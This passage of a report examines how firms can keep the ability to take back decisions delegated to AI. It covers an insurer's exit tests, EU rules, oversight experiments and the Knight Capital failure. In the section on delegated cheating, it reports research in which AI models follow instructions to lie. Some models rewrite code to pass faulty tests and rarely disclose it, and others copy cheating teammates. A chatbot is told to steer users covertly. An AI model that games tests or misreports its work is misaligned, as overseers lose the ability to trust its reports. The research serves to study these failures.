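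Correcting the record may not repair the harm to the person affected. The insurer can telephone customers whose refusals it has overturned and ask, for instance, whether they borrowed money, lived with a broken boiler or gave up on the repair in the meantime. It should also check refusals that nobody appealed, since some customers accept a wrong answer. The cost of reversing a refusal includes compensation for these losses as well as the original claim, and the time taken runs from the refusal to the day the money arrives. If the software wrongly refuses 2,000 claims a year and the insurer takes three months to notice, about 500 households will be waiting before anyone starts to put things right.

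**Staff skills.** An insurer can test whether its staff can still do the work by running a one-day drill. The remaining handlers settle a batch of claims from the original files, without seeing what the system suggests, and an experienced colleague checks the results. The drill shows how many claims each handler can settle and how many they get wrong, which a list of former handlers does not. It costs a day's wages and causes some delay.

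The insurer can use the results to calculate its fallback capacity. Suppose a practiced handler settles 15 claims a day and works 250 days a year, for a total of 3,750 claims. The original 60 handlers could settle 225,000 a year, a little more than the 200,000 that arrive. On an average working day, the insurer receives 800 claims. If it has kept ten handlers, they settle 150 of these, leaving 650. After 20 working days, the backlog is 13,000 claims.

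Even if the insurer had all 60 handlers back on the twenty-first day, it would need another 130 working days, about six months, to work through the backlog, because they would clear 900 claims a day, only 100 more than arrive. If they were out of practice and managed only ten claims a day each, they would clear 600, and the backlog would keep growing. Companies that have tried to restore human work have faced both lost skills and slow hiring.

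The ten handlers may still be enough if the insurer takes back only part of the authority. Suppose the system refuses one claim in ten and the fault affects only refusals. The insurer could let the system go on paying claims but send every proposed refusal to a handler. That makes 80 files a day, well within what ten people can do. The number of staff needed depends on which part of the authority the insurer wants to take back.

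**Data and records.** Handlers cannot settle a claim without the policy, the photographs, the correspondence and the payment history. The insurer can choose fifty open claims and try to rebuild each file from its own copies, with the supplier's software switched off. A rebuilt file passes the test only if a handler can decide the claim from it. The insurer also needs the rules that applied on the day of the loss and a record of which version of the system made each decision, so that it can find every claim affected by a fault. This requires storage and some programming, and restoring the files should take hours or days. If software decides every claim for years, the insurer will also have no recent human decisions to compare with the software's.

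**Supplier contracts.** The contract should let the insurer leave, keep the service running during the move, and receive its data in a format that other software can read. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, which reports the views of the compliance vendor Copla, notes that a company may be legally free to end a service but unable to move it in practice. The insurer can test this by moving one product, such as bicycle cover, to another supplier or back to its own staff. The cost of leaving includes paying for two systems while they run side by side. The time needed is the notice period plus the transition time measured in the trial.

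**Competitive pressure.** This layer is the hardest to test, because the company cannot include its rivals in a drill. Suppose other insurers also automate, settle simple claims within an hour and lower their prices. If a handler costs €60,000 a year, bringing back 50 of them costs €3 million a year, or €15 a claim. The board can work out how long the company could bear that cost and how many customers it might lose if claims took longer. It can also check whether the company has promised brokers settlement times that only software can meet. A company could pass the other five tests and still decide that it cannot afford to go back. Collingridge thought that competition narrows the options and makes people less critical, because firms compete to improve the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

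### Existing rules about exits

In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos called decisions that a company cannot reverse "one-way doors" and said it should make them slowly and with wide consultation. He said most decisions are reversible "two-way doors" that capable people should make quickly. He worried that large companies use the slow procedure for everything.

The rule helps sort decisions by how much care they need, and it fits the economic argument, since a company loses little by trying something it can undo. But it has only two categories, and it assumes managers can tell which type of door they are walking through at the time. The insurer's claims system might be a two-way door in its first month and become a one-way door by its third year without anyone making a second decision.

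Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, has published what amounts to a reversibility test for AI agents. Its five questions are whether a company can technically undo an agent's action, whether it can do so before the action has outside effects, what reversal costs, whether reversal removes the legal and reputational exposure, and whether the affected person would regard the harm as corrected. A weak answer to any of the last four moves the action toward the low-reversibility category, even if the software can undo it.

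Dataiku then recommends three levels of control. Internal drafts and other easily reversed actions need a named owner, logs and sampling afterwards. Routine messages to customers and other recoverable actions also need escalation paths and a rollback plan. Actions that are irreversible or expensive to reverse need a named person with authority to approve them beforehand, and senior managers must sign off on the design. Dataiku puts refusals to customers in this last group, so under its scheme the insurer should not let software refuse a claim without that person's approval.

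The article ends with an advertisement for Dataiku's governance product and provides no data on whether the test prevents harm. The questions are still sensible, particularly the one about the affected person, but they cover actions rather than the delegation as a whole.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which regulates how financial companies manage the risks of information technology, has rules for leaving a technology supplier altogether. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, lists insurance companies among those covered. Article 28(8), reprinted by Springlex (2022), requires financial companies to be able to leave a technology contract without disrupting their business, limiting their compliance with regulation or harming their service to clients. They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review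 them periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to remove the service and their data from the supplier.

These duties concern services that support critical or important functions, which would very probably include claims settlement at an insurer. Unified Compliance also quotes Article 30(3)(f), under which the supplier keeps providing the service during a transition period. For technology suppliers that the authorities have designated as critical, DORA also creates a supervisor that can demand documents and carry out inspections. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a supplier that does not comply with the supervisor's requests for information and access can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The penalty does not apply to the supervisor's recommendations.

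DORA comes close to the layered test because it requires companies to test their exit plans, but it is less certain that they do. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)* claims that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found generic and untested exit strategies. Orbiq offers a template for such plans, so it has an interest in making this claim, which is weak evidence without the inspectors' own reports.

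The EU's Data Act, published on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), addresses the problem by regulating suppliers. It followed voluntary codes of conduct that, according to the law firm Kennedys, the industry had been slow to adopt. Its rules on switching cover cloud services, including software that customers rent online, according to Penningtons' *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. The rules apply from 12 September 2025 to both existing and new contracts, according to Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts*.

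The supplier must set out in a written contract the customer's right to switch to another provider or to equipment on the customer's own premises, according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services*. A recital reproduced there describes switching as ending one contract, signing another, moving the data and, where applicable, getting equivalent functions from the new service. If the normal transition period is not technically feasible, the supplier must justify this within 14 working days and may propose a longer one of up to seven months, during which the service must continue (DATUREX, 2023). The customer may also extend the transition once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate (DATUREX, 2023).

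A seven-month exit may suit an insurer that is leaving over price, but one that no longer trusts the system, for example because it refuses valid claims, needs people who can take over within days. Switching to other software also counts as an exit under both DORA and the Data Act, so the insurer could move all 200,000 claims to a new supplier and meet every deadline without a person ever deciding a claim. The two laws help with contracts and data, but the insurer must look after staff skills and competitive pressure itself.

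### The cost of keeping an exit

Keeping the ability to take a delegation back costs money, and sometimes it isn't worth it. In the two-period example, the insurer gives up 2 million now to keep its staff, which isn't worthwhile if the chance of a bad system is below 10%. A company can reasonably keep a smaller reserve if it is very sure of its software, or uses it only for decisions whose effects are small and easy to repair.

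Waiting can also do harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where delay may avoid wasted spending but lets irreversible warming continue. If the insurer's software pays valid claims in an hour and its handlers take three weeks, more customers wait weeks for their money each month the insurer delays. A pilot reduces this harm because some customers get paid faster while the insurer tests the software.

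Being able to withdraw can also make a company more willing to automate. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that the option to disinvest later generally raises the incentive to invest, while the option to expand later generally reduces it. An insurer that can return to human handling might therefore try a system it would otherwise reject. For example, if the chance of a bad system were 50%, irrevocable automation would lose 2 million on average, but the pilot would gain 6 million.

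The insurer can also choose the cheaper option of taking back only the decisions to refuse claims. Ten handlers are enough for this, and at €60,000 each they cost €600,000 a year. This is probably the best first use of the money, since a wrong refusal harms a customer more than a slightly generous payment harms the insurer.

### Many small steps

Another objection is that a company could pass the test at every step and still end up unable to take the delegation back. Genus and Stirling trace Collingridge's preference for small, flexible decisions to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and note that small changes can have large cumulative effects.

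The insurer's staffing shows how this happens. Suppose it lets five handlers go at a time and, before each round, estimates the backlog that would build up if the system were switched off for 20 working days. With 55 handlers, there would be no backlog, because they can clear 825 claims a day. With 50, it would be 1,000 claims, and each further round of cuts would add 1,500. No round looks much worse than the one before, yet after ten rounds the insurer has ten handlers and a potential backlog of 13,000 claims.

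The remedy is to test the combined effect of the staff cuts rather than each round separately. Before the cuts start, the insurer can set a limit on the backlog it is willing to risk, say 5,000 claims after 20 working days. To stay within that limit, the remaining staff must clear at least 550 claims a day, which takes 37 handlers at 15 claims each. The first four rounds of cuts, down to 40 handlers, would pass. The fifth would leave 35 handlers and a backlog of 5,500 claims, so the board would have to make a new decision about the whole delegation.

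A limit of this kind works only if somebody enforces it when the system is doing well and the savings look easy. Collingridge wanted the groups with a stake in a technology to share power, each with a veto, and wanted scrutiny to continue long after the first decision. At the insurer, the operations manager who proposes the cuts should not also be able to raise the limit. The insurer also has to repeat the drill every year, because 37 handlers who have not settled a claim by hand since the last drill may no longer manage 15 a day.

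## Experiments on people who delegate to machines or supervise them

The insurer's drill measures how many claims its handlers can settle without the software, but not how people behave while the software is running. The head of claims might give the system an instruction she would be ashamed to give a handler. A handler might approve a refusal she would have questioned if a colleague had written it. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in short experiments with paid volunteers.

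### Cheating through a machine

Most people pass up some profitable lies because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest or look dishonest to others. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) suspected that delegating to a machine weakens this reluctance, because people can get it to lie without asking it to. They tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

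The main task was a die roll that only the participant could see. Participants earned money for ten reported rolls, from one US cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| Who reports the rolls | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
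| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each of the six possible results | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Chooses one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Sets a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

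The rates come from two experiments. In one, with 597 participants, the researchers decided who used a machine. In the other, with 801 participants, people in the machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, and those who did were about as honest as the people who had to delegate, so being forced to delegate does not explain the cheating.

To cheat with written rules, a participant has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, whereas with the dial she only has to turn it toward profit. A quarter of participants still cheated when they had to write the rules, compared with 5% of those who reported the roll themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to drop in this case. The result suggests that delegating makes some people less honest even when they have to say exactly what they want.

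The comparison is not exact, because the researchers had to define honesty separately for each method, and someone who moves a dial one notch toward profit may not think of it as lying. But the pattern held when they compared the numbers that the participants or their machines reported, and when they changed the dial's labels. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of the people who used the dial cheated as much as they could.

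Companies often instruct software by setting a target. The insurer's head of claims could tell the system to cut payouts by 5% without saying how. To get the same result with written rules, she might have to tell it to refuse claims for burst pipes if the customer was away, and she would probably not want to be identified as the person who wrote that rule. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret an instruction. For the insurer, this means writing out the grounds for refusal, though a quarter of participants still cheated when they had to give the machine explicit rules.

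Whether the agent is a machine may matter less than how vague the instructions are. In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules, and there was no evidence that people asked the machine for more cheating than they asked the human. In a later experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax on the declared amount, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

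No one in the dial experiments set the dial for a human agent, so a manager who gives her staff a vague profit target might get just as much dishonesty as one who gives the target to software. The experiments show that people behave worse when they set a goal for a machine than when they do the task themselves. An insurer that automates its claims moves from doing the task to setting the goal.

People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing a dishonest delegate. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If the insurer compares claims systems only by how much each one saves, it could end up choosing the one that refuses the most valid claims, even though nobody asked for that.

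Delegating decisions to artificial agents can encourage prosocial behavior under some conditions, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact. One of its examples is a 2022 experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues on a collective risk dilemma, a game in which everyone may lose out unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. Whether delegation does harm probably depends on what the task rewards and how people give their instructions.

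### Whether the delegate refuses

To test how often people refuse dishonest instructions, Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 participants to act as human agents and paid them extra for following the instructions they received. People and machines nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

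The researchers also swapped the instructions, giving machines the ones meant for people and vice versa. The gap remained, so it did not come from differences in how participants addressed the two kinds of agent.

An insurer that replaces 60 handlers with software therefore loses some people who would have refused to cheat its customers. But human handlers offer only limited protection, since 42% of the human agents cheated for a small bonus, and handlers who depend on their salary may find it harder to refuse.

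Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages to either the system's standing instructions or the end of the user's request: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. The ban at the end of the request worked best, but the messages usually reduced cheating without eliminating it. A ban this specific is hard to use at scale, because someone has to foresee each form of cheating. The insurer could forbid its system to refuse a claim merely because the customer reported it late, but only if someone had foreseen that the system might do so.

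All four models in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from before 2025. The compliance rates are therefore weak evidence about the systems a company would buy today, and there seems to be no published replication with current models.

Two newer papers examine the related question of whether models cheat when nobody has asked them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because one test contradicted the assignment. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the conflict in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test, and it clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those 103.

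These three models had each answered 200 written dilemmas beforehand without ever choosing the shortcut. A supplier's assurance that its model rejects cheating when asked about it is therefore weak evidence of what the model does in practice.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), seven models worked on coding tests in teams of agents. The same two Claude models again never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of cases when a teammate was honest, 78% when the teammate was silent and 98% when the teammate cheated. Because models and settings differ this much, a company cannot rely on an average figure for "AI". It would have to test the model it uses on its own task and in the intended setting, and test again after changing suppliers.

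### Whether supervisors feel responsible

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who supervises a machine deserves blame for its mistakes. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked whether supervisors feel responsible and whether this depends on how much choice they have.

The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times, for instance because of bad weather. Each time, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system grayed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

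Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about it, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. The insurer could reduce felt responsibility in the same way with a screen on which only the "approve" button works.

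Participants with one available action also made better decisions, but this follows from the design. The simulated AI was always right in the first nine rounds, the only ones that counted toward accuracy, so these participants could fail only by rejecting the action or not responding. If the AI had been wrong, they would have had to choose between a bad action and none. More surprisingly, participants with two options were not significantly more accurate than those with six, although the AI had removed four unsafe actions.

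All participants could reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejecting every option could not save the drone, and they warn designers against offering such pseudo-choices to make supervision look real. A claims handler has a similar pseudo-choice if she can decline to approve a refusal but cannot order the payment.

People can be more or less responsible than they feel. Porter counts the people who designed the one-button screen as principals, whatever the handler feels. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the supervisor's employer, so their experiment cannot show whether people who feel less responsible blame the company instead.

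### Which errors supervisors miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. Research on it began long before current AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that automating routine work makes people supervisors but deprives them of the practice they need to step in.

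Research published by 2024 also gave good reason to doubt policies that simply add a person to an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 review by Green to support the point that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability. It includes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues among its evidence that overseers miss errors or fail to intervene effectively. More recent experiments show which errors people miss.

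The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 people check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that supposedly came from an AI system, and had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves, and they scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven values correctly, a modest result given that someone who rejected them all would have scored 57%.

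Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

In the flooded kitchen case, the system made this last kind of error. Every date and sum in the file is correct, but the system treated a burst pipe as a slow leak. If all 2,000 wrong refusals a year were like this, and the insurer's handlers caught them at the same rate as Beck's participants, they would catch 620 and miss 1,380. Experienced handlers know the policy and would probably do better, but the insurer cannot assume they will easily spot an error just because they have the file in front of them.

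Participants spent no longer on wrong values than on correct ones, about 55 seconds in both cases. Taking longer over the whole task was linked to greater accuracy, but only after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The researchers also did not set anyone's pace, so the result does not show whether a handler would notice the burst pipe if she had two minutes instead of twenty seconds.

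Beck and colleagues also made the first three values all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. But three correct answers is a very short record, and a claims handler may have seen the system get three hundred claims right. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about their everyday use of AI said they checked its work at first and stopped once it was doing a good job.

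Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

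When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim for water damage in a kitchen, only the customer knows that something is wrong. The letter goes out on time and the accounts balance, so a handler who looks for missing documents and mismatched sums will find nothing.

### Advice from a system with its own interest

The systems in these experiments made mistakes but were not designed to influence the people checking them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happens when there is a commercial reason to steer users. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book to receive from a large catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five AI models.

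| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

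A persuasive chatbot led most people to choose a sponsored book without knowing which books it was promoting. The detection score was the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The chatbot was less effective when instructed to hide its persuasion, but about twice as many people still chose a sponsored book as chance would predict.

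More than half of participants still chose a sponsored book when the researchers warned them beforehand and labeled every sponsored book, and the difference from the unlabeled version was not statistically significant. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and offered a dollar in exchange for the chosen book, most people who had kept their book until then turned down the dollar.

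Someone choosing an e-book has little to lose and no colleague to question the choice, so the figures probably overstate the risk for a large purchase. The experiment still applies to the insurer's everyday decisions. Suppose a repair company supplies the assistant that helps handlers choose a builder. A handler could discuss each case with it, pick the builder herself and sign the order without noticing that the assistant favors its owner's firms. Her signature would be poor evidence that she controlled the decision.

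### Remedies for weak review

Beck and colleagues tested whether paying reviewers would make them more accurate. They offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and found no meaningful improvement. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Alternatively, people may already have been trying their best at a task they did not fully understand, in which case training would help more than money.

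When reviewers had to supply the right answer for each value they rejected, they rejected fewer values, apparently because rejecting one meant more work. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy did not change in the full statistical model. For the insurer, fewer mistakes of one kind do not make up for more of the other. If a handler must write a page of reasons to overturn a refusal but only click to confirm it, more customers will go without money they are owed.

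The choice of reviewer may matter more. In the same experiment, people who were skeptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. It still seems unwise to staff a review team only with people who advocated for the software.

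Another possible remedy is to hide the system's recommendation, at least until the reviewer has formed a view. Dissanayake and colleagues describe earlier work on "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think about a problem before or while AI helps them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in 2021 that these methods can reduce overreliance.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that overall accuracy can conceal the effect of a recommendation. It uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Suppose two handlers each decide 100 claims, of which 50 are valid. The first pays 40 valid claims and 20 invalid ones, and the second pays 30 valid claims and 10 invalid ones. Both decide 70 claims correctly, but the first leaves 10 customers without money they are owed and the second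 leaves 20.

In the notation of the theory, H is the share of valid claims a handler pays, F is the share of invalid claims she pays, and z converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Both handlers have a d′ of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling the claims apart. Their thresholds, c, are about −0.3 and +0.3, which means the second handler demands more evidence before she pays.

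In the experiment, people who saw no recommendations kept a conservative threshold, while those who saw them changed theirs over time, although performance stayed the same. An insurer that tracks only its handlers' accuracy could miss a shift like this, so it would need to count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately.

Another common proposal is letting users write rules in advance, which spares them constant requests for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with case-by-case approval and with an automatic mode. In the first 94 participants, the users' rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 19 points less than the automatic mode. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, but the result was similar in the larger final sample.

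Participants who reviewed actions case by case still approved 40% of the overreaching requests they saw. Those who had written their own rules approved 67% of the ones they saw, perhaps because they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones. This analysis was exploratory, so the gap needs confirmation. Individual users also wrote these rules for themselves, and a spending cap that specialists at the insurer write once and test before use might well work better.

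Dissanayake's participants readily noticed faults that triggered a failed check, so a company can also make silent defects visible by adding checks for them. The insurer's software, for example, could flag any refusal of a water claim where the file contains a plumber's report of a burst pipe. Such checks catch only errors that someone has anticipated, and a handler may come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that the refusal is correct.

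Köbis and colleagues suggest giving people who instruct machines the option not to delegate, or even making that the default. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future. But a manager with 200,000 claims to settle cannot handle them all personally.

### Supervision at work

Software developers are among the first employees to supervise AI agents every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

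The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the finished code, and they used four shortcuts to do so:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong.
- When they did not know the subject, they trusted the agent.

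One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

These shortcuts resemble what Dissanayake's participants did. Relying on passing tests is reasonable if the tests are good, but silent defects by definition pass them. Similarly, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on how people lose the ability to oversee agents, cites research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. The agreement between interviews and experiments makes it less likely that automation bias is just a product of artificial tasks.

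The developers also took precautions that the experiments did not include. Before an agent started, many listed actions it must never take, drew up a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One explained that with smaller tasks, "the margin of error is very low." A participant in Beck's experiment could do none of this, because she saw only the system's answer. The insurer's handlers are in a similar position if they see only finished refusals and have no say in how the system works.

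The developers checked code more carefully when the stakes were higher. Some let an agent "run wild" on a prototype but checked its code strictly when that code became part of an existing system. One read and approved every line of such code because colleagues in meetings would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. This suggests that reviewers check more carefully when they will have to explain the result to people they know. An online experiment with anonymous participants cannot easily reproduce that pressure.

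The interviews record what developers said about their work, not how many errors they missed. The researchers sought out experienced, heavy users at well-resourced firms and expect other workers to find supervision harder. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and they already felt obliged to recheck the whole result when an agent corrected one mistake. Longer tasks would leave more to review at the end.

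### What short tasks leave out

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their outputs, and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by finishing faster. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks suited to their work. Among the nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks.

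This is a serious objection to applying the online results to professional claims handlers. It does not rule out automation bias, since the experienced developers took shortcuts in their own jobs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* also found that expertise made people better at telling cases apart but did not protect them from the shift in threshold. Its participants were laypeople, however, so the finding may not extend to professionals.

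The rate of errors also differs. In Beck's experiment, more than half of the scored values were wrong. If the insurer's system refuses 20,000 claims a year and 2,000 of these refusals are mistakes, a handler who reviews only refusals will find that nine out of ten are correct. If she reviews every decision, wrong refusals are one in a hundred of the decisions she sees. People who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one, so the laboratory figures could overstate how well people do this kind of work, even if they understate the benefit of expertise.

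A task that lasts minutes also cannot show what happens over years, as the insurer's handlers lose practice, new recruits arrive who have never settled a claim alone, and managers raise the number of files each person must review. Dissanayake's interviewees described loss of skill as one of the drawbacks, but the researchers' experiment could not measure how it grows.

Köbis's participants acted alone and kept the money. In a company, the manager who sets the target may gain only indirectly from a wrong refusal, and her superiors, colleagues and perhaps a compliance officer could object. They might restrain her, or each might assume that somebody else has checked. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social element, such as a chance to collude.

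For these reasons, the insurer should not use an error rate from any of these experiments in its own plans. It can use the experiments to decide which weaknesses to look for, and then measure how its own reviewers perform, for example by planting known errors among their files.

Companies can also supervise software in ways that none of these experiments tested. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from specialists who monitor the system's combined results over days or weeks and can have it redesigned. An analyst who compares several weeks of refusals might notice that the system turns down water claims far more often when the customer was away, even if every handler missed the burst pipe in her own file.

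## Case reports of automated company decisions that caused harm

Failures inside companies can build up over years, and investigators sometimes reconstruct them in detail because they can demand documents and question staff. In the three cases below, a stockbroker's software traded billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered, the British Post Office prosecuted people because its accounting system showed missing money, and patients accuse a US health insurer of letting a predictive model end their care. For each case, we ask who chose to delegate, who could have stopped the system, what the company could undo, and who was held responsible for the harm.

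### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into "child" orders and sent them at high speed to exchanges and other trading venues. On 1 August 2012, the router sent millions of orders by mistake.

The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought against Knight. The company consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. According to the order, the fault built up over nine years:

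1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, or yes/no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
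4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because nothing told it that the parent order was complete.

In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

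Nobody at Knight decided to let the router trade without limit, so Greene's condition of a conscious choice was not met. But people did choose to leave dead code on live servers and to connect the router to the market without capping the orders it could send. Knight knew how to build such a cap, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

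Several Knight employees could have noticed the fault before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly trace them.

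Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no rule telling its technicians when to disconnect it. They looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, a common remedy for a bad software release. The previous version contained the fault, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. The staff could see that something was wrong and had the technical means to intervene, but they lacked effective control because nobody had planned how to stop the router safely.

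Most of the harm was to Knight itself, but some was to other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some people traded at worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and others at better ones. The loss left Knight with serious capital problems, and within a year its parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

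The regulator held the company responsible for the failure in its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the market. The company paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The order imposed no penalty on any individual.

The same rule did assign responsibility to a named person, by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify every year that its controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the company had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this fell short of certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that all the signatories believed Knight was compliant.

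Better wording would have changed little, since Knight had never considered in its reviews whether the router itself might malfunction. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of the company's trading desks mistakenly used test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### The Post Office and Horizon

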